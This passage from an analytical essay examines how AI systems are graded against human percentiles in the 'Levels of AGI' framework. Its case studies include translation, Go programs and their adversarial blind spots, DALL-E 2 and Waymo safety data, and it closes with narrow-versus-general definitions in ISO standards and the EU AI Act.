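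Testing a system against a sample of translators can't prove that it is Superhuman, because the best translator in the world may not be in the sample. Even if the system beat all 10,000 translators in a sample, 0.03 per cent of translators could still be better, which is 150 people in a profession of 500,000. Burnell and colleagues warn that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample. This problem mostly doesn't arise in chess, because the strongest players are well known and an engine can play against them, whereas translation has no world championship to identify the best translators.

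Real tests rarely come close to 200 people per task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, used more than 800 attempts by people, an unusually large number. But these covered 148 tasks, so each task had only five or six attempts on average. That may be enough to estimate how long a task takes, but it is too few to locate the 90th percentile.

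Many tests have no human results. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that ask AI systems about images, and only 49 gave a human baseline. Even when there is a baseline, an average score isn't enough to assign a level. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the subject average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and that leading models had reached 85 to 88 per cent. The models beat the average expert, but whether they beat 60 per cent of experts or 95 per cent depends on how widely the experts' scores vary.

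If the spread of human scores is available, one can estimate a percentile by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Morris, Altman and colleagues do this for AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. The students averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.99 standard deviations above their average. On a bell curve that is about the 98th percentile, which would make the model Expert at this task. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25, about 0.13 points below the score of roughly 14.38 at which Exceptional would begin.

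A difference that small shouldn't decide anything, particularly since the bell curve is least accurate at this end, because it has no upper limit and nobody can score more than 15. Counting how many students actually did better would be more reliable.

### Which people to compare with

The people in the AIME example were talented teenagers, whom most readers would not call "skilled adults". For a second task, a set of visual puzzles, Morris, Altman and colleagues used an ordinary human average instead of an expert one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at about the 16th percentile. They present the figures only to illustrate a method, but some of the gap between the 98th and 16th percentiles could come from the change of reference group.

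The invented translation system shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it outperforms 88 per cent of professional translators and everyone who isn't one. If professional translators make up a share s of the reference group, the system outperforms a share 1 − 0.12s of the group.

| Reference group | Share who translate professionally (invented) | Share the system outperforms | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
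| Professional translators | 100% | 88% | Competent |
| Adults fluent in both languages | 10% | 98.8% | Expert |
| All adults | 1% | 99.88% | Exceptional |

The same test result gives three different levels, depending on the group the system is compared with. A much worse system that lost to every professional but beat everyone else would still be Expert in the second row and Exceptional in the third. The choice of group makes little difference for tasks that almost every adult can do, such as recognising a friend's face. It matters most for specialised skills, where people also most want to know whether AI can replace an expert.

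Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill, but this doesn't settle which row is right. The fluent, literate adults in their English-writing example include hundreds of millions of people who have never written for a living, so that group is closer to the second row than the first. To explain why DALL-E 2 is Expert, they say its pictures are better than most people can draw, which sounds like the third row.

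There is a good practical argument for a demanding comparison group, because employers don't hire people at random, as Todd points out, so beating a randomly chosen person at a job isn't very interesting. The skilled adults in METR's study, for example, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even so, they succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

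A group like this may also be more skilled than the typical person in the profession, in which case a system would get too low a level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, therefore requires developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they were recruited. Developers must also disclose likely biases, for example if all the experts came from one research group.

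The framework compares a system with people skilled in each task, so the reference group changes from translators to chemists to tax lawyers. Nobody is as good as the median professional in all of these fields. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of professional skills than any person who has ever lived, and the name "Competent" seems to understate that requirement.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) avoid this by comparing AI with one kind of person throughout. They define an AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". This sets a lower bar for specialised work, since a well-educated adult can't usually translate a contract or design a drug. Because the definition describes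 a person and not a sample of people, it can provide a pass mark but no percentiles.

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal does use a sample. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg from the 2023 paper, recommend a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want the group to cover the full range of human ability, but also to have the knowledge that adults normally acquire through schooling.

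For the translation system, this would be close to the bottom row of the table, and a rating of Exceptional would be far too generous. But a broad sample makes much more sense for Burnell and colleagues, who want to test basic abilities such as attention, memory and reasoning, which everybody has to some degree. It also means that the 50th percentile in the 2026 proposal and the 50th percentile in Levels of AGI are different standards, and a system could pass one and fail the other.

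### Whether "human level" means anything definite

Some critics think the comparison fails whichever group of people it uses. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" is not a well-defined standard, because people differ in education, culture, upbringing and the tools they have, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. On this view, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition.

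Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, illustrates the problem by describing a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913, and it fails. The company replies that most people can't do that either. Both sides have a point because they are comparing the AI with different people, or perhaps with the same people working with and without a pencil.

The natural reply is to say exactly which people one means. Romero and colleagues agree that claims of human-level performance depend on the sample, but they conclude that researchers should agree on one, much as they once agreed on the length of a metre. They propose the population of the whole world. A task's level then depends on how few people could do it:

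L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B is 10, a task that one person in 10 can do is at Level 1, and a task that one in 100 can do is at Level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of one part of it, such as one country or age group. The predictions were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points on a set of verbal and number puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the predictions also correlated less closely with the full sample's results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the smaller groups' unadjusted results did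 (about 0.83). Extrapolating to the whole world, where people differ even more, seems premature.

The world's population is also a fairly easy group to beat at most intellectual tasks, because it includes small children and people with dementia. It can still be used to measure performance, but a system that outperforms 90 per cent of humanity at tax law may be of no use to a tax lawyer.

Stating the sample answers the complaint that "human level" has no fixed meaning. "Better than 88 per cent of professional translators" is a definite claim, and anyone who doubts it can test more translators. Stating the sample doesn't show that it is the right one, but the right sample can reasonably depend on the purpose. An employer needs to know how a system compares with the people who would otherwise do the job, while a psychologist may care more about the general population.

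Majumdar also argues that even if everyone agreed on a human baseline, matching it wouldn't make a system general, because people aren't general either. They are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and very bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic. Yampolskiy holds the same view. This argument affects the general column of Levels of AGI far more than the percentiles. A translation system can be better than 88 per cent of translators whether or not translators are general intelligences. But calling a system general requires a list of tasks, and a list of things people can do is limited by human abilities.

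### Tools and time

People's abilities also depend on their equipment, and a commenter on Todd's post objected to all definitions based on human ability for this reason. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and much more again with the software package Mathematica. Time makes a similar difference, but only one of the 49 reports with human baselines in the audit by *HumanVQA* stated a time limit.

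Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They give the example of self-driving car safety, where a comparison with a driver who has no modern safety aids wouldn't be very informative, because the real alternative is a driver who has them. In their 2026 paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but they call this a simplification.

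Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison more equal, but tools can still change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers, even if people get a search engine too. Taking the tools away from both sides would solve this problem, but few people would ever use the system without them.

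Deciding which AI tools to allow is harder. If the 200 translators could use the system being tested, they could hand in its translations, and the system could hardly outperform them. If they could use no translation software at all, the system would be compared with a way of working that many translators have given up. A sensible compromise, similar to the self-driving example, is to allow whatever the translators would use if the new system didn't exist.

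*TasteVal* (2026) offers another solution by allowing AI help only with the parts of a task that nobody is grading. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and compares them with 24 experienced researchers. The researchers had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for both. But the researchers had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI. Before starting, each also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

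This arrangement keeps a researcher from losing merely because they program slowly, but it doesn't produce a percentile. Some tasks had only two human attempts, and the better one became the expert baseline. The test can therefore show whether a system beat the best human attempt, but not whether the system is Competent, Expert or Exceptional.

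## Why narrow systems are hard to assign to a level

Many of the levels that Morris and colleagues give to narrow systems are open to dispute, although a narrow system seems much easier to place than a general one. It has one task, so nobody has to list a thousand tasks or decide how many count as "most". Most of the disputes are about what the task is, who the human competitors are, and which of a system's results count, so testing more people would settle few of them.

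### Where the task begins and ends

Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest scans (all the figures here are invented). The program is better than 95 per cent of radiologists at flagging lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, so it is Expert at that task. It is better than 55 per cent of them at reporting on the whole scan, including the heart, ribs and airways, so it is only Competent at that. A radiologist's full job also includes choosing the right scan for a patient, comparing it with older images and discussing the result with other doctors. The program outperforms fewer than half of radiologists at the full job, so it is Emerging there.

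The same program therefore has three levels, and the narrowest task gives the highest one. A program can drop a long way even if it is only slightly weak at the additional work. Suppose that a scan can show ten kinds of problem, and a report is correct only if it is right about all ten. The program is right about nodules 99 per cent of the time and about each of the other nine problems 95 per cent of the time. A radiologist is right about each of the ten 96 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chances of a fully correct report are

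program: 0.99 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.62

radiologist: 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

The radiologist writes more correct reports, despite being clearly worse at nodules and only one percentage point better at everything else.

The company could also narrow the task further. If it counted only large nodules on scans from one make of machine, the program might be Exceptional. A company that can choose the task after seeing the results has a reason to choose a narrow one.

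Morris and colleagues define a narrow system by a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". This definition requires a clear boundary but gives no rule for where to draw it, and the tasks in their examples vary widely in scope. AlphaFold's task is one step in biological research, while Siri's is roughly anything people ask their phones. They rate Siri as Competent, but it would have outperformed nearly everyone if they had graded it only on multiplication.

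It is probably most useful to define the task as the work that somebody plans to hand over to the system. A hospital that wants a second opinion on nodules can rely on the first of the program's three levels, while one that plans to employ fewer radiologists needs the third. In either case, a meaningful description names the specific task, as in "Expert at flagging lung nodules" rather than "an Expert radiology system."

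### AlphaFold and the missing human competitors

AlphaFold has a clear task, predicting protein shapes. Morris and colleagues call it Superhuman because it does this "above the level of the world's top scientists", but scientists don't normally predict protein shapes in their heads, so it is unclear what AlphaFold is better than.

One option is to compare AlphaFold with a scientist who has no equipment. AlphaFold easily beats everyone, because nobody can work out the positions of thousands of atoms from a list of several hundred amino acids. But a far less accurate program would also beat everyone, so this comparison would put both at Level 5 (Superhuman). Morris and colleagues seem to accept this consequence when they discuss superintelligence. They write that a system with a skill people lack would outperform all humans by definition, and suggest that communicating with animals might be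 one such skill. By that reasoning, a program might be rated Superhuman even if it correctly interpreted only one whale call in ten.

The second possibility is to compare AlphaFold with a scientist who has a laboratory. Scientists establish protein structures by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through crystals of the protein. Researchers judge AlphaFold's predictions against the results, so AlphaFold can hardly be more accurate than the experiments. It can be faster and cheaper, since an experiment may take months and a prediction takes much less time. By this comparison, AlphaFold would be Superhuman in speed but not in accuracy.

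The third possibility is to compare AlphaFold with scientists who use prediction software. This is probably the fairest comparison, but it mostly compares AlphaFold with other programs. If a rival group released a better program, AlphaFold would no longer outperform all scientists and would lose its rank, even though its predictions were as good as before.

For a task like this, knowing what percentage of people the system outperforms adds very little. A biologist who wants to use a predicted structure needs to know how far it is likely to be from the experimental one, and can find that out without comparing the system to people.

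### Calculators, SHRDLU and the bottom of the scale

A calculator should be at Level 5, "Superhuman", by the rule that puts AlphaFold there, since nobody can match it at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues instead put it at Level 0, "No AI", along with compilers. Only Levels 1 to 5 depend on performance, so a system can be at Level 0 however well it performs.

SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971, is one level above the calculator. It took typed English commands and moved blocks around in a simulated world. Like a calculator, it followed rules that people had written, but it was much less useful. Ranking the two differently because of how they work would conflict with Morris and colleagues' principle that only a system's results count. More likely, SHRDLU ranks higher because following an English sentence still seems to require intelligence, while arithmetic no longer does. Arithmetic seemed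 to require it too when people were employed as "computers" to do calculations.

Morris and colleagues give no test for telling AI from other software, and some systems could be classed as either. Suppose a spelling checker looks up every word in a list and finds more mistakes than nine out of ten people do. If looking words up isn't AI, the checker is at Level 0. Its developer then replaces the list with a machine-learning model that finds exactly the same mistakes. The checker rises three levels to Expert, where Morris and colleagues place spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly, even though it performs no better than before.

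The scale also has a gap at the bottom. Level 1, Emerging, begins at the ability of an unskilled person, so a chess program that loses to beginners is too weak for it. The program can't be at Level 0 either, because that level is for systems that aren't AI. Robots that fold laundry worse than any adult have the same problem. Adding a level for AI systems that are worse than an unskilled person would fix this, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the calculator.

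Whether SHRDLU belongs in Emerging depends on how one defines its task. Within its world of blocks, it could follow many commands about as well as a person. But if its task was to follow English instructions in general, it was worse than a small child and should be in the gap below Emerging.

### Go programs and their blind spots

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has clear rules and many human experts, so Go programs don't raise the difficulties that AlphaFold and SHRDLU do. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at Level 4, the 99th percentile, and its successor AlphaZero at Level 5.

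The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from one game that AlphaGo lost. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported on the loss. Having lost to a human, AlphaGo hadn't clearly outperformed 100 per cent of humans. Deep Blue, which lost one game in its winning match against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is also at Level 4.

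However, "AlphaGo" refers to several programs. A later version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, and another, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. By the same reasoning, these versions should be at Level 5. A level given to a product's name may be wrong for most of its versions.

A system's level also depends on its settings. KataGo, a Go program, can choose a move immediately or first search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that without search, their version of KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 "visits", or steps of search, per move, it was much stronger than any human. The same program can therefore move up a level when its owner gives it more time or a faster computer.

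Even at the stronger setting, KataGo had a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to attack a fixed copy of it. The attacking program could look up how KataGo would respond to a position, but otherwise played by the normal rules. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

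The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often predicts a loss only one move before the capture.

The attacking program is otherwise a poor player. The project's game records, *Human games*, include two games in which Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. People can also learn the trick. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Kellin Pelrine, another team member, as a strong amateur. He used the trick to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo program on a Go server. He had studied the attacker's games but played without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat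 practically anyone.

These results are a problem for any scale that puts players in order. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no ranking of the three can place every winner above the loser.

One could instead rank players by their results against everyone. Suppose KataGo, 99 professionals and Pelrine enter a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. KataGo beats almost all the professionals and probably loses to Pelrine, who, as an amateur, loses to most of the professionals. KataGo would very likely finish first, even though one of the humans can reliably beat it. The phrase "outperforms 100% of humans" could mean finishing first or beating every opponent, and KataGo qualifies only in the first sense.

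Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now calls such programs "typically superhuman". KataGo's creator, David Wu, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, rejects the label because strong human players can beat the programs. Wu's description seems the most accurate because it covers both the programs' average strength and their worst-case failures.

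From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original attacker then won almost no games, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others, and trained new attackers against each. The table includes some of their results and a figure from Scientific American for the third defence.

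| Defence | New attackers' win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions that contain the trick | 91% against the version of December 2023 (512 visits); 56% against the version of May 2024 (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other | 81% (512 visits); 42% for a different attacker (65,536 visits) |
| A different kind of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

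The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already met and badly against new ones. Most of the new attacks only changed the shape of the ring slightly, which would hardly make them harder for a person to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found a completely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that only faces itself doesn't meet opponents who play strangely.

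AlphaZero also learned by self-play. Another team attacked a copy of it, and Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90 per cent of games when the copy didn't search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the copy at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional. There is little reason to put AlphaZero above AlphaGo if Superhuman requires a program to have no such weakness, and if average strength is enough, the later versions of AlphaGo belong at Level 5 too.

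A level also leaves out the conditions a system plays under, such as handicaps and time limits. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin had five hours per game plus extra time at the end, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the other two. Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99 per cent at the start of the deciding game, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

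Shin needed the head start to win, so his victory doesn't show that KataGo is less than Superhuman. It does suggest that, at these time limits, the best human and KataGo are fairly evenly matched when the human begins two stones ahead. Level 5 has no upper limit, so we can't tell from the level alone whether the gap between them is two stones or ten.

### DALL-E 2 and its users

KataGo's performance depends on how long its owner lets it search, and an image generator's depends heavily on the user's prompt. This is why Morris and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 2, which they rated as Expert, was only Competent in practice. They cited user studies that found prompts hard to write, and online marketplaces where skilled users sold good ones. Those sales suggest that describing a picture in plain words often wasn't enough to get DALL-E 2's best work.

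The level therefore belongs to a system together with its user. It also depends on which pictures count. Suppose that one in five of a user's images is good enough for Expert (again an invented figure). If the user makes ten and keeps the best, the chance of getting at least one good image is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The first image DALL-E 2 produces usually falls below the Expert level, but the best of ten usually reaches it. Human artists also throw away sketches, so it isn't obviously unfair to let DALL-E 2 do the same. But somebody has to recognise the good image, and a user who can't will get less from the system.

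Morris and colleagues also counted DALL-E 2's bad images, keeping it below Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced unreadable text. They seem to have treated these failures much more severely than Go programs' blind spots, since KataGo's relatives AlphaZero and AlphaGo are at Levels 5 and 4. This is somewhat reasonable, because a customer who orders a poster will notice six fingers immediately, while most Go players would never have discovered the ring trick by themselves.

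Which result matters depends on the purpose. An office that wants illustrations should care about what its staff typically get. Someone studying how people could misuse a system should care about the best results its most skilled users get, because one skilled person may be enough to cause harm. For a system that people will try to fool, such as a fraud detector, the worst case may matter most. A single level can't describe typical, best and worst results at once, so evaluators would have to say which they graded.

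### The same level in different fields

Morris and colleagues rate both Grammarly and DALL-E 2 as Expert. At most, this means that each system outperforms nine-tenths of the people in its own reference group, and the groups are very different. Most fluent adults have written every day since childhood, while most people hardly ever draw. The shared rating therefore doesn't show that Grammarly corrects grammar as well as DALL-E 2 draws, and we have no common unit for comparing them.

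The same percentile can also mean a small lead in one field and a huge lead in another. Suppose the median person scores 100 in two fields, and scores in both follow a bell curve. In the first field people are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of 2, and in the second it is 30. The 90th percentile is about 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so Expert begins at

first field: 100 + 1.28 × 2 ≈ 103

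second field: 100 + 1.28 × 30 ≈ 138

Two narrow systems can share the Expert label but differ in how much they would change results in their fields. Where experts are barely better than ordinary workers, replacing a worker with an Expert system would change little, but it could transform the results in a field where the gap is large.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. If Grammarly misses a comma, the sentence usually still makes sense, but an equally rare mistake by a driving system on a busy road could kill someone. "Expert" performance might therefore be good enough for Grammarly but unacceptable for the driving system.

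*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars by four properties rather than putting such different systems on a single scale. The properties are autonomy, generality, the complexity of the system's goals, and efficacy, which is roughly how much it can affect its surroundings. AlphaGo and a Waymo car are both narrow, but a driving error can injure people, while a bad move in Go only loses a game. The four properties are more useful than a single scale for deciding how much supervision a system needs, but less useful for choosing between two Go programs, whose descriptions would probably be almost the same.

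### A careful comparison with human drivers

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones would require a standard set of tasks. This is a reasonable defence, because the examples are meant to illustrate the scale and no important decision depends on SHRDLU's level.

The scale also works much better within one well-defined task. In ordinary chess, for example, it separates a program that plays like an average club member from Deep Blue, and Deep Blue from Stockfish. The task, the rules and the reference group are the same for all three, so a higher level means a stronger player.

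Driving is a harder case because roads, weather and traffic vary, but researchers can compare AI systems with people doing the same work. Waymo runs robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
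|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Calculating the crash rates for human drivers took most of the work. Waymo used police records of crashes in the same cities and counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excluded freeways. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most. These choices matter because crash rates differ between cities. By Waymo's adjusted figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's cars in Phoenix with human drivers in San Francisco would be misleading.

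Crashes are also counted differently for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo has to report every injury crash to the federal government, while people don't report roughly 32 per cent of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The correction is uncertain, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it.

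The reported 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 instead of 58. If we take the 58 as exact, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent.

This is the company's own analysis, but other evidence supports it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. Jang's own study compares the kinds of crash instead of their number, so it doesn't require data on how far the cars drove. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from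 behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two happen equally often.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers who could be injured, which is a reason for caution when comparing injuries. Among the more serious crashes, those of driverless cars were less likely to injure anyone, but the empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of this difference. Empty cars should affect Waymo's airbag figures less, and those figures also show a large advantage for its cars.

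Morris and colleagues argued that a self-driving car should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in which the choice of human drivers made little difference. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with assistance systems.

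Even with all this evidence, it is hard to say which level Waymo has reached. The comparisons show that it has far fewer crashes than average, but levels depend on percentiles, which are hard to get from crash records. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. At the human rate in the table, that driver would expect 0.21 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13 serious crashes in a lifetime, and the chance of having none is about 88 per cent. Since most drivers therefore have no serious crashes, counting them can't separate the best tenth of drivers from the rest.

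The average risk is also higher than a typical driver's if a minority of reckless or drunk drivers cause a large share of the crashes. With an advantage of 80 or 90 per cent, Waymo is very likely safer than the median driver, which would make it at least Competent. Determining whether it is Expert or Exceptional would require an estimate of how much risk varies among drivers.

The task needs a boundary here too. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence of how they would drive on mountain roads or in unfamiliar towns. The results also cover only safety, and a good driver has to arrive on time too. "Much safer than the average human driver on city streets in five US areas" is long for a label, but a passenger or regulator would learn more from it than from "Level 3".

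### Why narrow systems need higher levels for the same use

The same level also means different things in the narrow and general columns. This difference appears in Morris and colleagues' estimates of when each kind of system is likely to succeed in the roles on their autonomy scale.

| Role of the AI | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant, which helps when someone asks | Expert | Emerging |
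| Collaborator, which works as an equal | Expert | Competent |
| Expert, which leads while a person assists | None likely; Exceptional is possible | Expert |
| Agent, which works by itself | None listed | Exceptional or superintelligence |

The first row reflects the fact that general systems are uneven, since people can use a chatbot that is Emerging overall for just the tasks it does best. They can't do this with a narrow system that is Emerging at its task, because it has only one.

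The last two rows have a different explanation. Someone who leads a project has to know when to ask for help, what colleagues have understood and when the goal has changed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the three most independent roles may work well only for systems with skills like these. A chess engine lacks these skills and won't gain them by calculating better moves. A narrow system can still be a collaborator when the task is as limited as chess training, where the player sets the goal and can handle everything else.

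These are forecasts from 2023, not test results. The first row doesn't mean that every Emerging general system is as good a consultant as an Expert narrow one, though a buyer could read it that way. A law firm that wanted summaries of contracts would still have to test a chatbot on that task, because the chatbot's overall level doesn't show which tasks it does well.

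## The binary test: is a system narrow or general?

People who call an AI system narrow or general usually use one of three criteria: what its developers built it for, how many kinds of task it can do, or whether it can take on new tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Stockfish is narrow by all three, because its developers built it for chess, it does nothing else, and it can't learn draughts from a rulebook. The criteria conflict for a shop's chatbot that runs on GPT-6 Astra but will only discuss orders and refunds. The chatbot has a narrow purpose, but the model behind it can do thousands of other things.

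### Purpose, range and learning

A system's purpose is easy to look up but can be a poor guide to what the system does. Developers first train a language model on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text, but in the process the model also learns to translate, summarise and do some programming.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines narrow AI by its purpose and general AI by its range. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, while general AI handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance". These definitions aren't opposites, so a system can meet both or neither. A shop's chatbot focuses on a specific problem but may also be able to do a broad range of tasks well, in which case it meets both. A household robot that attempts every chore and does them all badly meets neither, because it has no specific problem to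 address and its performance isn't satisfactory.

The standard doesn't specify what level of performance is satisfactory, or for whom. It also gives "AGI" as another name for general AI, but notes that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for a system that can do every task a human can. The ChatGPT of 2023 could be an AGI in the standard's main sense, if its users were satisfied with it, but not in the stronger one.

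Even counting the tasks a system can do is hard. ISO/IEC defines a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal. Its examples include sorting items into classes, ranking them and grouping similar ones. A program that did all three with a shop's customer records would be doing three tasks by this definition, although the shop's owner might think of it as one marketing tool.

ISO/IEC's draft amendment *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), planned for publication in March 2027, would add the term "foundation model" for a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". A model that did forty different jobs in biology and nothing else would qualify, but the amendment doesn't settle whether such a model is narrow or general.

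Goertzel's test is based on learning, a more demanding criterion than range. In this test, a narrow system typically needs a human to reprogram it when its task or context changes slightly. If a chess club let pawns move backwards, a programmer would have to change Stockfish before it could play, while a club member could start immediately. The member would play worse for a while, though, because many familiar openings and endgames would no longer work. For people to pass, the test has to allow some loss of performance, and Goertzel doesn't specify how much.

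It is also unclear what counts as reprogramming. Someone can explain the new pawn rule to a chatbot in a sentence, without changing its code. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, regards even this as human configuration. On this view, people who write a prompt, choose documents for a model to consult or train it further are still adjusting the system for each task, so the human "has been moved, not removed". This seems too strict for prompts, since new employees also need instructions and nobody concludes that their intelligence is narrow. Kriuk's objection is stronger for further training, which can require new data and an engineer.

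Kriuk also requires a general system to change its own structure to suit a problem. A large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree, a simple series of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better. Kriuk concludes that making models bigger has only produced "broader narrow intelligence". But people don't become decision trees to solve such problems either. They can write one down and follow it, and so can a chatbot. If only a system's results count, as Morris and colleagues hold, there is little reason to add this requirement.

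How long the learning lasts matters too. A chatbot can learn an invented game from its rules and play it for the rest of a conversation, but it starts the next conversation without those rules unless its developer has given it some form of memory. ISO/IEC use a separate term, "continuous learning", for training that continues while a system is in use. A chatbot might therefore pass a test of learning within a conversation but fail a test of continuous learning.

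Goertzel isn't troubled by the lack of an exact definition, because biologists have no agreed definition of life and still study viruses. This is a good defence for a researcher, but it doesn't help a company that has to know whether a law applies to its model.

### The line in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to models it classes as general. Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

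The definition mainly tests the range of tasks a model can perform. The model's purpose matters little because the definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, so a broad model sold as a legal assistant still meets it. The definition doesn't mention learning new tasks or specify how many tasks make a range wide.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a numerical threshold, but it measures the computation used in training rather than how general a model is. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), to meet the guidelines' criteria a model must have been trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. It must also be able to generate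 language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

A common approximation gives a sense of how much training this is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

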